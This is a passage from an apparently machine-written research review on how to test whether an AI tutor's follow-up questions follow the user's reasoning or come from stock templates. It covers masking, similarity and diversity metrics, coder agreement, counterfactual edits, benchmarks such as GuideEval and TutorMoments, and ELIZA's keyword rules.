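Questions built from the same template can look different because they include details from each conversation. An assistant might ask one user, "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" and another, "You said the second job pays more; what assumptions are you making?" When the researcher replaces each user's claim with a placeholder, both questions become "You said [claim]; what assumptions are you making?"

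In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared the comments that six language models and 61 teachers wrote on school essays. They masked each comment by replacing quotations from the essay and any suggested new wording with placeholders. Before masking, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more alike in meaning than the teachers'. After masking, they were 48% to 59% more alike, so quotations and suggested wording had accounted for more of the apparent variety in the models' comments than in the teachers'.

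Masking can go further and hide topic words throughout the text. *POSNoise* (2020), a method for identifying authors by their style, replaces topic words with their parts of speech but keeps function words, such as "without", and a list of stock phrases. This could turn both "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" and "Did scores also rise on courses without a tutor?" into "Did [noun] also [verb] on [noun] without a [noun]?", although both questions could be well tailored to users who had made the same kind of argument. "What assumptions are you making?" would become "What [noun] are you [verb]?", which hides what the assistant keeps asking about.

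The same trade-off appears in research on authorship. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) reports that masking proper nouns made one model about 10 percentage points more accurate when the topic changed. Masking all common nouns hardly helped when the topic changed, and it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on texts from a single domain. For follow-up questions, it therefore seems sensible to mask names, numbers and the user's own claims, keep general words such as "assumptions" and "evidence", and report the results with and without masking.

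### Comparing words, grammar and meaning

The simplest way to compare the masked questions is to count the word sequences they share. Self-BLEU, a common score of this kind, is high when each text has many short word sequences in common with the others. It would rise if the assistant kept using "what assumptions are you making", but it would largely miss a paraphrase such as "What are you taking for granted?"

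Comparing questions by their wording can miss many repeats. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that trained on maths questions it wrote itself, with a penalty for repetition based on shared word sequences. When GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 200 of the questions by the task they set, the three most common types made up 59.5% of them. The word-based method had split the largest type across 22 groups, so the penalty treated many repeats as new.

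*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that longer texts tend to look more repetitive, and that these scores are not meaningfully comparable between texts of different lengths. The researcher should therefore report how long the questions are, and should compare the questions alone, because a repeated opener such as "That's an interesting point" might make tailored questions look templated.

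Another approach is to compare grammar instead of words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, labelled every word in a collection with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences of labels. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a grammatical pattern but only one word. In summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' texts contained at least one of the common six-label patterns, compared with 38% of human-written texts. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, which follow a set format, the figures were much closer, at 88% for the models and 83% for people.

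Short questions are also formulaic, because English allows few ways to build them. The stock question "What assumptions are you making?" has the same grammar as "Which streets are you comparing?", which might be well tailored to the user with the cycle lane. The stock question can also be reworded as "What are you assuming?", which has different grammar. Grammatical patterns are therefore more useful for finding questions that a person should read than for deciding which ones are templates.

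To compare meaning, researchers generally use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One can picture each list as an arrow, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. For n questions with arrows z₁ to zₙ, the average over all pairs is

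$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

*Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) subtracts this average from 1 to score how varied a model's questions about a picture are, and treats a low score as a sign of repeated templates or near-paraphrases.

Embeddings can show that "What are you taking for granted?" resembles "What assumptions are you making?", but they also respond strongly to topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) compared model responses to unrelated prompts. Two responses from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and two from different models had a similarity of 0.109, so a model's writing habits had almost no effect on similarity once the topic changed. A stock question with no topic words would still stand out, but one with topic words added could easily be missed unless those words are masked.

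Average similarity can also fail to show that an assistant is drawing on a short list of questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 44 people about ten fixed areas of psychology, writing a new opening question on each area for each person. Questions about the same area had an average similarity of 0.61, and questions about different areas 0.34. If a researcher took one of these questions at random from each interview, only one pair in ten would concern the same area. The average similarity would then be about 0.37, barely higher than for questions about different areas, even though the interviewer covered the same ten areas with everyone. Grouping the questions made the repetition much easier to detect. When Su and colleagues assigned each question to the area whose other questions it most resembled, 99% went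 to the right area, compared with 10% by chance.

### Counting question forms

Grouping questions into forms comes closest to the definition of a template, because a form is what stays the same when the wording changes. In an invented example, a researcher sorts 100 questions from 100 conversations into five forms:

| Form | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | "What assumptions are you making?" | 40% |
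| Evidence | "What evidence do you have for that?" | 25% |
| Alternatives | "Could something else explain it?" | 15% |
| Change of mind | "What would change your mind?" | 10% |
| Definitions | "What do you mean by that word?" | 10% |

If p₁ to p₅ are the shares, the chance that two random questions have the same form is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.40^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.265$$

This match rate of 26.5% is also known as the Simpson concentration. Another summary is the entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the form of the next question:

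$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 2.10 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common forms that would be just as hard to predict. Here it is about 4.3, a little less than 5 because the assistant uses some forms more often than others. An assistant that used 20 forms equally often would have a match rate of 5% and an entropy of 4.32 bits. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Simpson concentration responds more to a few dominant items, and entropy to how evenly items are used overall. Both are worth reporting, along with the shares themselves.

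The results depend on how finely the researcher divides the forms. Splitting "assumptions" into assumptions about facts and assumptions about causes, with 20% each, would lower the match rate to 18.5% and raise the equivalent number of forms to 5.7, even though the assistant's questions would be the same. Turns with several questions can also distort the results. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 model-written metaphors about time by what they compared time to, the equivalent number of comparisons was 6.2. Excluding responses that offered several metaphors to choose from lowered it to 1.9, and 85% of the remaining responses compared time to a river. The researcher should therefore settle the list of forms in advance and count only one question per turn.

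People or a language model can do the sorting, but neither should be told which questions came from the assistant. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the kinds of task and comment in their study, and human labels for samples of 100 matched the model's 88% to 96% of the time.

A set of 100 questions forms 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each question appears in 99 of them. The match rate is therefore less precise than it would be with 4,950 independent pairs. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, whereas treating the pairs as independent would give 1.2.

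### Human tutors answering the same conversations

A match rate of 26.5% could reflect the users' arguments, since good tutors would also ask about evidence often if half the users had drawn conclusions from weak evidence. Human tutors, whose questions already serve as control items in a transplant, can provide a baseline by writing one question for each of the same 100 conversations. If their questions match about as often as the assistant's, the users' arguments may explain the repetition, but if they match only 10% of the time, the assistant is repeating itself more than the conversations require.

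*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study of sameness in model output, shows why such a baseline matters. It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8. The only reference point was the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, which the paper describes as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

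Schaeffer and colleagues then compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, so much of the similarity came from answering the same request. But the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of it. Without human responses, they could not tell whether people, who have long compared time to a river, would have been any more varied.

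*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with people's. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and sampled 23 models 50 times per prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. With another embedding model, the human figure rose to 0.727 and the repeated-answer figure to 0.870. People's answers were more varied with both embedding models, but the change shows that the same similarity score can mean different things with different embedding models.

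Comparing one model with many people also builds in a difference in variety, because people have different habits. If 100 tutors write one question each, their questions will probably be more varied than 100 questions by a single tutor. Some tutors should therefore write questions for many of the conversations, so that the researcher can compare the assistant with individuals as well as with the group. The tutors also need supervision so that they don't have language models write their questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the responses as a baseline.

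### Repeated samples from the same conversation

For the other baseline, the researcher returns to the same point in each conversation and has the assistant generate its next question many times. If these questions are no more alike than questions from different conversations, the conversation is not shaping the question.

The table applies this to four imaginary assistants. The first three use the five question forms in the same overall proportions as before, so you could not tell them apart from a list of one question per conversation.

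| How the assistant chooses a form | Match rate between conversations | Match rate within a conversation | Entropy within a conversation | Information from the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, whatever the user says | 26.5% | 26.5% | 2.10 bits | 0 bits |
| Half the time by the conversation, otherwise at random | 26.5% | 44.9% | 1.60 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Entirely by the conversation | 26.5% | 100% | 0 bits | 2.10 bits |
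| Always asks about assumptions | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last column is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within a conversation. It is the mutual information from the automated transplant, applied here to forms instead of exact questions and measured in bits. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, use the same split to separate the variety that comes from different prompts from the variety that a model adds by itself:

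$$H(X) = H(X \mid T) + I(X; T)$$

Here X is the output and T is the prompt. The method applies this to embeddings, so it needs no list of forms. It compares outputs for similar prompts instead of sampling each prompt repeatedly. Unrelated conversations may have few similar prompts, so repeated sampling is safer for this test.

Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low, which can distort the comparison. With ten samples per conversation, the assistant that chooses at random would appear to get roughly 0.3 bits from the conversation when the true figure is zero. The match rate over pairs of samples doesn't have this bias. However, an assistant set to have no randomness will ask the same question every time, so its match rate within a conversation will be 100% even if it chose that question for an irrelevant reason. The researcher should use the settings that ordinary users have,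 and can also reword the user's message slightly between samples.

The comparison also needs to use masked questions or question forms. Unmasked questions from the same conversation share a topic, which raises their similarity regardless of what the assistant is asking. Even surface-tailored questions would therefore seem to depend heavily on the conversation if they were compared by raw embedding score.

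### Repetition in tutoring and feedback

There is little direct evidence about follow-up questions, but in studies of related tasks, models overuse a few kinds of response. In Tan and colleagues' study, 73% of the models' comments on essays were requests for mechanical fixes, compared with 48% of the teachers'. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers'. Questions made up a smaller share of the models' comments than of the teachers'.

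Training two small models on the teachers' comments made questions more common, but not more varied. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the models' comments, compared with 27% of the teachers'. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did, and used stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" For one of the models, embedding similarity barely reflected this repetition. After masking, its comments had an average similarity of 0.278, close to the teachers' 0.257.

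*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) reports a pilot study of language models as tutors. In 90% of the dialogues, the tutor relied on a single strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. Some repetition is reasonable because all the dialogues were about logical fallacies, but the questions should still vary with the fallacy.

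Models also produce less varied questions than people when they play the user. *RealityTest* (2026) collected questions that people might ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The average distance between two questions (1 minus their similarity) was 0.85 for people and 0.53 for a set written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This again compares many people with mainly one model.

Some of this sameness may be a side effect of making models more useful. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Across 15 tasks, the finished models gave less varied answers on average than the raw ones, but the answers were clearly better.

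### Variety without tailoring

A developer might instruct an assistant to vary its questions because repetition can count against the assistant. This could lower every similarity score without making the assistant pay more attention to the user. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the equivalent number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

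Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted models for more varied maths problems. The new problems used a wider range of numbers, but 64% were still plain calculations, compared with 81% before the change and 49% in a human-written curriculum. Incoherent output can also raise diversity scores, as in Davey and colleagues' study, where some of the smallest models scored as highly diverse in Japanese and Basque because their answers had degenerated into meaningless strings of characters.

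An assistant that picked each question at random from 500 different stock questions would do very well on a test that only measured similarity across conversations. Two questions from different conversations would match only once in 500 times, probably less often than the questions of good human tutors. But repeated samples from a single conversation would match just as rarely, which would show that the user's words had no influence on the choice. If repeated samples match more often than questions from different conversations, something in the conversation is affecting the choice, though it could be just the topic.

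## Checking whether a question depends on the user's reasoning

To test whether an assistant's questions depend on the user's argument and not just the topic, a researcher can have people mark which part of the reasoning each question addresses. The researcher can also change one part of the reasoning and see whether the question changes.

### Marking each question's anchor

Coders need something to mark, so the researcher breaks the user's argument into numbered claims and inferences before anyone reads the assistant's questions. The argument about the cycle lane has four parts:

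1. Claim: the street had 12 accidents in the year before the lane opened.
2. Claim: it had 7 in the year after.
3. Inference: the lane caused the fall.
4. Inference: the street is now safer.

Someone who knows the subject then marks the inference that most needs examining, which is the one where a plausible answer could most weaken the conclusion. This follows *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), which suggests that a good critical question points to reasons to rebut the argument. The method in *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* also sets the target of each question in advance.

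Walton's standard questions for each form of argument can help with this answer key. *TRACE* (2026) lists two for causal claims: "Could a third factor produce both variables?" and "Could causation run in reverse?" Mild weather could explain the fall in accidents just as well as the lane does, though it isn't quite a third factor, because it didn't cause the lane to be built. Reverse causation is less obvious, but the council may have built the lane because the street had just had an unusually bad year, in which case accidents would probably have fallen anyway. Both questions lead to inference 3, so it goes on the key.

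Coders who haven't seen the key, and don't know whether a question came from the assistant or a human tutor, then fill in this sheet for each question:

| Item | What the coder records | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The number of a claim or inference, or "none" | Choose the part of the argument without which the question would lose its point |
| Type | General, topic or task, claim, or inference | Use "general" if the question would suit an argument about anything |
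| Already answered | Yes or no | Answer yes only if the user's own words settle the question |
| Reason | A few words | Say what the answer could change |

The researcher adds the last judgement, whether the anchor is on the key, by comparing the two lists. Applied to the cycle lane, the sheet gives these results:

| Question | Anchor | Type | On the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" | 3 | Inference | Yes |
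| "Do as many people use the street as before?" | 4 | Inference | No |
| "Where do the figures 12 and 7 come from?" | 1 and 2 | Claim | No |
| "How do cycle lanes affect local shops?" | None | Topic | No |
| "What assumptions are you making?" | None | General | No |
| "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" | None | General | No |

The last question names a claim without using it, so the coder ignores the quotation.

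The rules borrow from *HelpCoach*, which counted a student's question as specific about knowledge only if it named one piece of course knowledge and did more than copy the task instructions. "What should be in data" passed, because "data" is a part of the programming framework that students had to learn. "What is wrong with this" failed, and so did "How should I go about the label from step 4", which only refers to the instructions. Similarly, an assistant's question must be about an identifiable part of the user's argument and do more than repeat the user's words.

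Education researchers code teachers' replies in a similar way. *Conceptualizing Important Facets of Teacher Responses to Student Mathematical Thinking* (Van Zoest, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a full coding scheme. *Teachers' Responses to Instances of Student Mathematical Thinking* (Stockero, Van Zoest and colleagues, 2020) reports that teachers used only a few kinds of action but tended to incorporate students' ideas explicitly, so a small repertoire doesn't rule out tailoring.

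There is also some evidence that anchoring a question to what a student said helps them learn. All the teachers observed in *Eliciting student thinking in elementary school mathematics* (Franke, Webb and colleagues, 2007) asked students to explain how they had solved problems, but it was further questions about specific parts of those explanations that helped students go on to give complete and correct ones.

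Replies can also seem helpful but do poorly on anchor coding. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had two model judges score replies from SocraticLM, a small model trained on Socratic dialogues. Among replies without factual errors, one judge rated 92% as giving the student something to act on, and the other rated 65% that way. But the judges rated only 5% and 2% of replies, respectively, as clearly locating the student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues also read the replies and saw many general follow-up questions that had little to do with the mistake.

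### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should independently code at least a sample of the questions. *HelpCoach* reports much lower agreement on the chatbot's replies than on students' questions. A reply could cover several topics, and two coders' lists of topics matched exactly only 71% of the time. Coding one question per turn avoids part of this difficulty.

Percentage agreement can look better than it is if most questions fall into one category. Suppose two coders sort 100 questions as follows:

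| | Coder B: general or topic | Coder B: claim | Coder B: inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: general or topic | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A: claim | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: inference | 5 | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 70 questions. Each coder put 60% of the questions in the first category and 20% in each of the others, so random sorting in those proportions would give 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck much as Krippendorff's alpha does, compares the two:

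$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} = 0.46$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Even this figure overstates agreement on questions about inferences, the category that matters most. Each coder found 20 such questions, but only 10 questions were in both sets. The researcher should therefore report agreement for each category as well as overall.

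A kappa of 0.46 would not be unusual for this kind of task. Calvo Figueras and Agerri reached 0.54 after three rounds of improving their guidelines, even though annotators had to give a reason for rejecting a question. One permitted reason was that the question "introduces new concepts not present in the intervention", meaning the text under discussion. A strict coder could use that rule to reject the question about streets without a lane, since the user never mentioned other streets. Coders therefore use the sheet for follow-up questions to record which part of the argument a question is about, not whether its words come from the user.

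Experts may also disagree about the key, because deciding which inference needs examining takes judgement. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked experienced maths teachers to judge moments in real tutoring sessions. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for more support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for whether it called for a harder challenge. The key can therefore reasonably list more than one inference, and the researcher can report results for the top choice alone and for the whole list.

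Language models can do some of the coding, but they are least reliable on borderline questions. The best of three models matched the labels in *HelpCoach* about 83% of the time. Petukhova and colleagues' two model judges both rated few of SocraticLM's replies as clearly locating a mistake, but one rated 63% of them as doing so to some extent, and the other only 8%.

### Changing one step of the argument

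Anchor coding can't distinguish a tailored question from a stock question that happens to suit the argument. For example, "Could something else explain it?" is about inference 3, which is on the key, but the assistant may ask every user that question. A counterfactual edit tests this by changing one step in the user's reasoning, keeping the rest the same, and generating the question again.

In the cycle-lane conversation, the researcher could add one sentence to the user's message: "Accidents also fell on comparable streets without a lane, but by less." Before seeing any new questions, the researcher would then predict what an assistant that tailors its questions would do.

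| Question | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" | Should disappear | The user has answered it |
| "How similar were those streets before the lane opened?" | May appear | The argument now depends on the comparison |
| "Could something else explain the fall?" | May stay | The comparison deals with the weather, but not with a speed camera on this street |
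| "Where do the figures 12 and 7 come from?" | May stay | The figures haven't changed |
| "What assumptions are you making?" | May stay | It fits both versions |

Only the question about other streets should disappear after the edit. If the assistant still asks it, the assistant isn't following the argument, even if the question fitted the original well. If the assistant asks about assumptions both times, this shows only that that question didn't depend on the step that changed.

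To test the stock question about other explanations, the researcher needs to edit the user's message so that it no longer draws any causal conclusion, such as "I don't know whether the lane had anything to do with it." If the assistant still asks the question, it is probably using a template for any message that mentions a change.

Editing a different step of the user's reasoning also helps. If the user says the figures come from published police records, the question about their source should disappear, but the question about other streets should remain. If both questions disappear after either edit, the assistant may only be reacting to a longer or more careful message.

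### Paraphrases and repeated samples

The researcher needs many samples from each version of the conversation, because comparing one question from before the edit with one from after it proves very little. The imaginary assistant that picked at random from five stock forms had a match rate of 26.5%, so its question would change form 73.5% of the time even if the researcher changed nothing.

Repeated samples show how much the questions vary by chance, but not whether any change of wording would have had the same effect as the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a paraphrase as the main control. It measures what fraction of the text the edit changed, then has a model reword the original to a similar extent without changing its meaning. It also tries a simpler control, adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt.

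For the cycle lane, a paraphrase might be "The street had 7 accidents in the year after the lane opened, down from 12, so the lane made it safer." But the edit makes the message longer, so adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length matches it more closely: "The lane is painted green, and it runs past the library and the station." Using both controls takes little extra work. For example, a researcher might generate 50 questions from each version, then have coders who don't know which version each question came from count how many ask whether accidents fell elsewhere.

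| Version | Questions about accidents elsewhere | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Paraphrase | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Comparison with other streets added | 4 of 50 | 8% |

The edit lowers the share by 44 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence does, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The drop from the original is 52 points, but part of that might come from adding any sentence at all. If the irrelevant sentence had lowered the share to 10%, the researcher would have learned almost nothing about reasoning from the edit. These figures come from one conversation, so to describe the assistant, the researcher would repeat the procedure in many conversations and treat each one as a single result.

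A general test can also be run without coders. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) samples the same number of responses to the original prompt and the edited prompt. It measures how similar the responses to the original prompt are to one another and to the responses to the edited prompt, then applies a permutation test to the difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach to report the size of the shift and a p-value. However, the test would probably count "You mention comparable streets; what assumptions are you making?" as a shift because the wording has changed, so the coders' counts are better evidence of what the assistant is asking.

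This kind of test can be almost useless with the wrong baseline. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from equation-solving sessions and removed one kind of information at a time from the prompt, such as the student's errors or correct steps. They generated one response per prompt from each of three models and compared the responses' embeddings. Only one of 15 tests was significant, for the effect of student errors on Llama3-70B (p = 0.035). With 15 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the probability of getting at least one significant result by chance is 54%.

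But the other 14 tests don't show that the models ignored the student. To estimate chance variation, Borchers and Shou shuffled responses across all 75 moments, which mixed replies to different equations. To be detected, the effect of removing the student's errors therefore had to be about as large as the effect of changing the problem. In 11 of the 15 tests the p-value was above 0.9, which suggests that replies to the same moment stayed more alike than shuffled replies, as expected. Repeated samples from each unchanged prompt would have given a fairer baseline.

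### GuideEval's paired students

*Discerning minds or generic tutors?* introduces GuideEval, a benchmark that is the largest published use of such edits on Socratic tutors. It is built from 800 conversations, sampled from 7,899 real ones between students and a Socratic tutoring model, mostly on middle-school science. Annotators corrected factual errors in the tutor's turns and labelled each student message as a right answer, a wrong answer, or an expression of understanding or confusion. The paper then adds counterparts that change only the student's latest message, for example from a right answer to a wrong one. This gave 5,177 samples: 1,190 with right answers, 1,181 with wrong answers, and 1,403 each with understanding and confusion.

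The authors had 15 models continue these conversations, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies on three things. One was whether the tutor recognised that an answer was right or wrong. Another was whether it moved on when the student was ready and explained differently when the student was stuck. The third was the depth of its question, on this scale:

- 0: no question.
- 1: recall or confirmation, such as "Do you understand?"
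- 2: calculation or another operation, such as solving an equation for x.
- 3: reasoning or transfer, such as "If the condition changes, will the answer change?"

To validate the judge, the paper compares its scores with human annotations. The two agreed on 89% to 97% of items, depending on the measure, and the range was the same for the three levels of question depth. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and they show only that GPT-4o-mini could apply the scale as people did.

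GuideEval measures adaptivity as the average depth of questions after a right answer minus the average after a wrong one, and likewise for understanding and confusion. The printed columns for these two differences appear to be interchanged for nearly every model. GPT-4.1's questions averaged 2.2153 after understanding and 1.9658 after confusion, a difference of 0.2495, but that number appears in the column for right and wrong answers. The paper's discussion, which describes lower adaptivity for right and wrong answers, fits the corrected order. Recalculating from the printed depth scores gives these differences:

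| Model | Understanding minus confusion | Right minus wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | −0.03 |

These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 asked the deepest questions of any model after right answers, but its questions were only slightly simpler after wrong ones. The paper also includes examples in which it replied in much the same way to opposite student messages. In one failure, a student answered 30 when the correct answer was 36, and GPT-4.1 congratulated the student and carried on.

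Most models adapted more to understanding and confusion than to right and wrong answers. A student who writes "I'm a bit confused" tells the tutor there is a problem, but the tutor has to spot a wrong answer itself. The user who credits the cycle lane doesn't mention a problem either, so the column for right and wrong answers is probably the better guide to how these models would have treated that argument. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

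The adaptivity score also measures only changes in depth, not changes in content. A tutor that asked "If the condition changes, will the answer change?" after every right answer and "Do you understand?" after every wrong one would score 2, five times Gemini's best, although it has only two questions and never mentions what the student did. Conversely, a tutor that asked a different, well-aimed calculation question for each answer would score 0, because all its questions would be at level 2. Pairing two wrong answers, as in a near host with the same problem and different reasoning, would test whether the question depends on the specific error.

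GuideEval has no paraphrase control either. Each average covers more than a thousand samples, so random variation matters little. But the edited messages may differ from the real ones in length or style, which could explain some of the small differences.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) used real differences between students instead of edits, and also found that models responded similarly to different students. The tone and length of the models' comments hardly varied with students' grades. University instructors identified a misconception in 15.0% of their feedback comments, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% in three sets of model feedback. However, the instructors' comments averaged 59 words and the models' 23 to 28, so the instructors had more room to discuss misconceptions.

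### Changing the student's method

Edits can also change how a student is solving a problem without making the solution wrong. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) used 150 programming problems, each with a slow solution, a better one and the best one. A simulated student proposed one of these approaches, and a model judge decided which approach the tutor's next reply led towards. The tutor counted as supportive if its reply led towards the student's approach or gave general advice.

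Four models, including Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS 120B, were supportive in 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up. When the student's idea was sound, three of them did better if the conversation opened with "What's your current approach to the problem?" than if the tutor began with its own advice. So a stock opening question can help a tutor respond to the student later.

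This measure can overstate or understate tailoring. A tutor that gave everyone the same general advice would score 100%. A tutor can also score zero while responding closely to what the student said. In one example, a student planned to compare every pair of numbers in a list. The tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, pointed out that this would be slow for long lists and asked whether the student could store the numbers already seen. That question wouldn't count as supportive because it leads away from the student's method, but it addresses the method's weakness. Generating several replies to each of the three approaches on the same problem would show whether the tutor's question depends on the student's choice.

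### Replaying real tutoring decisions

Simulated students and edited messages may differ from what real people write. TutorMoments, a 2026 benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, starts from transcripts of one-to-one online tutoring, almost all in maths, with American students in grades 2 to 7. Twenty-seven teachers marked moments when a tutor made, or should have made, an important choice, and explained in their own words whether the student needed more support or was ready for a harder challenge. The researchers cut the transcript at a marked moment and had a language model take over as tutor for three turns, with another model playing the student.

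They replayed 520 moments, half calling for support and half for challenge. One prompt told the model only to use what it knew about great tutoring. A more detailed prompt explained when to support students and when to challenge them. The researchers counted how often each tutor challenged students who were ready without giving excessive help, and they also measured how much the tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment:

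$$D = \sum_i r_i \log \frac{r_i}{s_i}$$

Here r is a move's share of all the tutor's moves when the moment calls for challenge, and s is its share when the moment calls for support. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the mix of moves is the same in both kinds of moment. If requests to justify an answer made up 40% of moves in one kind of moment and 20% in the other, and all other moves formed a single category, D would be about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

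| Tutor | Challenged ready students: plain prompt | Detailed prompt | D: plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 79% | 0.132 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 65% | 0.153 | 0.203 |
| GPT 5.5 | 5% | 53% | 0.050 | 0.128 |

The human tutors in the transcripts scored 18% and 0.177, but they are not a model of good practice, because the teachers had instructions to flag ineffective moments. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 made nearly the same mix of moves whatever the student needed. The detailed prompt greatly improved every model's appropriateness, but didn't always make them more responsive. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 challenged ready students four times as often, but its moves differed no more between the two kinds of moment than they had with the plain prompt. It may have scored better largely because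 it challenged students more in both.

When models with the detailed prompt adapted to students who were ready for a challenge, they did so almost entirely by asking them to justify their answers. Most of these models made such requests 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. "How did you get that?" may be the right question at that moment, but a tutor can ask it without having followed the student's working.

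The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. Claude Opus 4.8, which described and classified the tutors' moves, found only 55% of the challenges that teachers had noted in a test set, so the percentages for challenge may be too low. The scoring also didn't hide the kind of moment from the model, which could have described the same question as a challenge in one kind of moment and as support in the other. That would exaggerate the differences between moments, so coders in a counterfactual test shouldn't know which version of the conversation produced a question.

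## Questions that quote the user but are still templates

An assistant can do well on several of these tests by putting the user's words into a stock question, without following the user's argument. This technique requires so little that a program from the 1960s could use it.

### ELIZA's rules

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that held typed conversations, with replies modelled on those of a psychotherapist. He explained how it worked using the example of a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". The foreigner can still ask, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule works whatever the words after "I am" mean.

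ELIZA took its rules from a script, which Weizenbaum printed in full. If a user typed "My street is safer because accidents fell after the lane opened", the script would handle it as follows:

1. **Keywords.** ELIZA looks up each word in its list of keywords and finds "my" and "because". It also changes "my" to "your".
2. **Ranks.** "My" has a rank of 2 and "because" has no rank, so ELIZA uses the rules for "my".
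3. **Taking the sentence apart.** The first pattern for "my" needs a family word such as "mother", so it fails. The next pattern needs only "your", and it splits the sentence into "your" and everything after it.
4. **Putting it back together.** This pattern has four stock replies, which ELIZA uses in turn. One of them adds "Why do you say" to the front, giving "Why do you say your street is safer because accidents fell after the lane opened?"
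5. **Memory.** Because "my" was the highest-ranked keyword, ELIZA also stores a line for later, such as "Earlier you said your street is safer because accidents fell after the lane opened." It can use this line when a later message contains no keywords.

The memory rule produced perhaps the most perceptive-looking reply in Weizenbaum's sample conversation. The user mentioned early on that a boyfriend had made them come to the session. Much later, the user typed just "Bullies", and ELIZA asked whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend. ELIZA had found no keyword in "Bullies", so it fell back on a stored line.

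If the sentence doesn't contain "my", ELIZA responds to "because" instead, and one of its four stock replies is "What other reasons might there be?" That is quite a good question for the user with the cycle lane, since mild weather might be another reason. But ELIZA would choose from the same four replies if someone typed "The soup tastes odd because the pan is new."

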